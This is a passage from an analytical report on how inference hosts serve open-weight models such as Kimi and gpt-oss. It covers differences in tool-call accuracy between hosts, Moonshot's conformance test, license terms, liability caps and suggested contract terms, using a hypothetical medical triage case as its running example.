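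| vLLM engine, K2-0905 | 80% or more | 1,325 | 1,274 | 76% |

The two lowest scores came from opposite problems. If the comparison used the official runs in the table, Nebius's endpoint called a tool in only about 485 of the 1,274 cases where the official API did. Chutes's endpoint made nearly all the expected calls, but also about 1,750 that the official API hadn't made. In a hospital, an assistant with the first problem might never alert a doctor, while one with the second might send so many alerts that staff stop reading them.

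Some of these differences probably had a common cause and weren't the individual hosts' doing. On K2-0905, Together, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volc got the format right in 72% to 73% of calls, close to the rates for the open-source engines SGLang (73%) and vLLM (76%). vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run the model on the engine as "broken", while Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors.

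Moonshot's advice to hosts points to another cause. The model can produce tool calls that software can't read if the labels of earlier tool calls don't follow a certain pattern. Moonshot's API corrects those labels automatically before passing them to the model. This step was part of Moonshot's serving stack, not the weights, so a host could load the right weights and still get worse results. Moonshot also advised hosts to add software that forces every tool call into the right format. That prevents crashes but can hide other faults, because a correctly formatted call may still contain the wrong drug or dose.

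### What has changed since, and what the test misses

Moonshot released a broader test with its K2.6 model in 2026. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company explains that many complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings. It now enforces the temperature and top-p for reasoning on its own API. But it had also found widespread differences between its API and other hosts that were harder to explain. The new version has six parts:

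| Test | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Settings check | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings; it must pass before the other tests start |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing different kinds of images |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and damage from compression that appear only in long answers |
| Tool calls | The two measures from the first version |
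| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks; Moonshot hasn't released this part |

The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that costs $720, which a commercial host can afford each time it changes its engine. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test their setup before customers arrive. It works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in that software, and has promised a public leaderboard.

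None of the six tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or gives safe medical advice. In the triage case, the assistant gave its dangerous advice in ordinary text, so the tool-call test would have missed it. The long mathematics test might have detected damage in the 4-bit copy, but Kadadekar's compressed models showed that a model can keep its general quality while its refusal rate falls sharply. Passing the tests shows that a host's setup works, but the model it serves could still be less safe than the one the developer tested.

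A host could also prepare for the test, because half of the tool-call requests are public and included in the testing toolkit EvalScope. Wu and colleagues warn that a host could recognize a fixed set of requests like this and route it to a better setup.

Moonshot also has an interest in the result, since it competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, a newsletter about the test, directs readers to Moonshot's own API. Nothing suggests that Moonshot rigs the scores, and anyone can rerun the public half of the test. The test compares hosts with Moonshot's official API, so it can't reveal a fault in Moonshot's own servers.

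### How hosts of gpt-oss differed

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and differences between its hosts appeared within days. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports how the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model a mathematics competition 32 times on each host. These are the median scores:

| Host | First results | August 20 |
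|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored customers' reasoning-effort setting, so every request got medium effort. Customers who asked for high effort received a fluent answer and no error message. Microsoft fixed the fault after the results came out, and Azure's score rose by 13 points.

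OpenAI had meanwhile added a compatibility test to its repository so that hosts could check whether they handled tool calls correctly. It also published a guide, "Verifying gpt-oss implementations", which warns that getting the models to perform as expected "might take some time".

A developer's published scores aren't always a reliable target for hosts. The host Fireworks AI fixed several bugs in its own gpt-oss setup and then scored higher than OpenAI had reported. It believes OpenAI's tool-calling results were 5% to 10% too low, because of bugs or a different test setup. Fireworks has a commercial reason to advertise high scores, but if it is right, a host could match OpenAI's numbers and still have a fault in its setup.

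### What hosts tell their customers

Hosts and resellers often disclose who made a model but leave customers to ask how it runs. OpenRouter, for example, has an "unknown" label for precision. NVIDIA states on its Kimi K3 page that it neither owns nor developed the model, and links to Moonshot's model card. The page also refers to a "Modified MIT License", although Willison (2026) points out that the K3 license no longer uses that name. In its customer terms, Databricks calls the Kimi models "proprietary models developed by Moonshot" and presents them as a first-party offering.

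A model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer is buying. Li and colleagues distinguish a model family, a named variant and the exact released weights, and note that many catalogs don't clearly separate the three. In their data from late 2025, 23 of 29 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Wu and colleagues note that the model name a server returns with each answer is only the host's claim.

The engine's version matters too. If Azure had published its vLLM version, a customer could have found out that it was too old to support the effort setting. A host could list the hash of the weights, the precision, the template version and the engine version on one page.

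It can even be unclear which company should publish this page. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft's customers can use Moonshot's model through Fireworks. A customer who buys from Microsoft may therefore need to know what Fireworks has changed.

### What the licenses require

Open-weight licenses mostly protect the developer. The license for Kimi K2, like the MIT license it is based on, excludes the developer's liability for any claim arising from the software. The Moonshot AI license for Kimi K3 goes further and offers the model's outputs "as is" too. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a separate usage policy under the Apache 2.0 license, which has a similar disclaimer. Apache 2.0 lets a host give its customers a warranty, but only at the host's own risk, and the host must cover any resulting claims against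 the developer.

The K3 license also requires a company that sells access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The requirement doesn't apply to companies that only relay requests to another host, or to products with the model built into specific features. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Mistral, a French developer, used a blunter rule for its Devstral 2 model. Willison quotes a license that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

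The K3 license doesn't require a host to use a particular template or precision, or to pass Moonshot's test. It exempts customers of "certified inference partners" from some of its conditions. But it doesn't define what a partner has to do to be certified, so a hospital shouldn't read the phrase as a guarantee of quality.

The separate agreements could contain such requirements. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) relayed an August Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on their clouds. Moonshot has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller platforms, according to Outlook Business. A developer that negotiates with a host can insist on a current template and regular tests, but it will then find it harder to argue in court that it had nothing to do with how the host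 ran its model. A developer that earns a share of the host's revenue from the model also has a reason to be lenient when it tests that host.

### Caps, indemnities and the injured patient

The contract between the host and its customer often matters more than the terms between the developer and the host, because it determines who ultimately bears the cost. For example, Databricks's terms for the Kimi models forbid customers from using the outputs to build a competing model and make customers responsible for complying.

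Cloud contracts also commonly cap the host's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the software company behind the triage assistant pays its host €3,000 a month, which makes the cap €36,000. In the European example, the software company paid the patient €200,000 and could recover €172,000 from the host. With an enforceable cap, it would recover only €36,000 and bear the other €164,000, even though the evidence pointed mainly to the host.

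An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and either the host or its customer may give one. A host may agree to protect its customers against copyright claims but not injury claims, while its terms require customers to cover any claims that third parties bring against the host. The software company could then have to compensate the patient for harm caused by the host's outdated template and also reimburse the host for the patient's claim against it.

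These terms generally don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them. Moonshot's "as is" clause couldn't stop a stroke patient from suing Moonshot, though the patient would still need a valid legal claim. But someone who signs up for a chatbot directly may have accepted terms that limit where or how they can sue.

### Does responsibility follow control?

Developers of open-weight models often argue that they can't take responsibility for what strangers do with the weights. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, makes the general case for assigning responsibility according to what each party controls. In his view, the Drupal project isn't responsible if somebody uses the software to run a fraudulent website, because the site's owner controls the content. But the project controls how it handles security flaws,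 so it must prepare a fix and warn site owners. Buytaert would similarly make AI developers responsible for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and supervision, and users for deliberate misuse.

The inference provider is not on this list, but the same principle applies to it. In the triage case, only the host controlled the serving stack, so the host should be responsible for the unsafe advice the stack added, and the software company for its own omissions.

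The opposing argument is that developers know what will happen to their weights. Compression is routine, and careless hosting is common enough that Moonshot built a test for it. Moonshot writes that "open-sourcing a model is only half the battle". If a developer can foresee a problem and easily prevent it, it seems wrong to excuse the developer because someone else made the final mistake.

Developers can build some safeguards into the weights, where a host can't lose them by accident. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training. A host that uses the wrong template or omits a filter won't restore skills the model never learned, though someone could still add them with further training. This approach works for skills that most users don't need, but it wouldn't have helped the stroke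 patient, whose safety depended on the model keeping its medical skill after compression.

The developer could have trained and tested an official 4-bit copy, as Moonshot did for K3. If that copy had behaved like the original weights, the replay figures suggest the rate of unsafe advice would have been about 4.0%, even with the outdated template. A clear warning that the old template was unsafe might have reduced the rate to 3.0%, if the host had acted on it. Either step could have prevented more than half of the unsafe answers.

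That is a good reason to expect commercial developers to test the most common formats and engines, publish the results and announce changes to the template. At the assumed $720 per run, testing three formats on three engines would cost about $6,500. But that reason doesn't justify making developers pay for every host's mistakes, because they can't test every combination of engine, chip and setting, while a host can test the one setup it sells. A university that releases a research model may not be able to afford even nine runs.

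The two principles mostly agree if control includes control over information. Only Moonshot knew that its API corrected the labels of tool calls, so it was Moonshot's job to tell the hosts. In the triage case, the developer should share the blame if it replaced a faulty template without telling anyone, or if its instructions contradicted each other. If the developer clearly announced the new template and warned against untested 4-bit copies, the host should bear full responsibility for ignoring that notice.

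### Terms to agree before anything goes wrong

A software company can settle many of these questions in its contract with the host. The contract should start with a precise specification. Wu and colleagues divide what a host advertises into the model, its version, its precision, the serving settings and interface behavior, such as the format of tool calls. The contract should also specify the chat template, because the triage host got that wrong.

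If the company buys through a reseller, these terms must also bind whoever runs the model. A small company may be unable to change a large host's standard terms, but it can compare hosts on these points before choosing one. The periods below are suggestions, and the third column assumes that the host follows the contract.

| Term | What the host agrees to | Effect in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
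| Specification | Serve weights with a stated hash, precision, template and engine version, and reject settings it can't apply instead of ignoring them | The company would have known about the 4-bit copy and the old template before launch |
| Testing | Run the developer's conformance test and the customer's own safety cases before each change | Emergency cases could have revealed the unsafe advice |
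| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of planned changes, same-day notice of urgent fixes, and notice of any new template from the developer | The company could have asked for the new template when it came out |
| Log retention | Keep assembled prompts, output tokens, settings and seeds for 90 days, and old setups for at least three years | The update on March 13 wouldn't have destroyed any evidence |
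| Replay access | Run a saved setup again for the customer or an independent investigator, at cost | The investigator could have compared all four combinations of template and weights |
| Cooperation after an incident | Preserve evidence within hours, disclose known faults within two days and help with reports to authorities | The company could have named the template and precision in its first report |
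| Liability | Exclude injury claims from the cap and from the customer's indemnity | The company could have recovered the host's full share |
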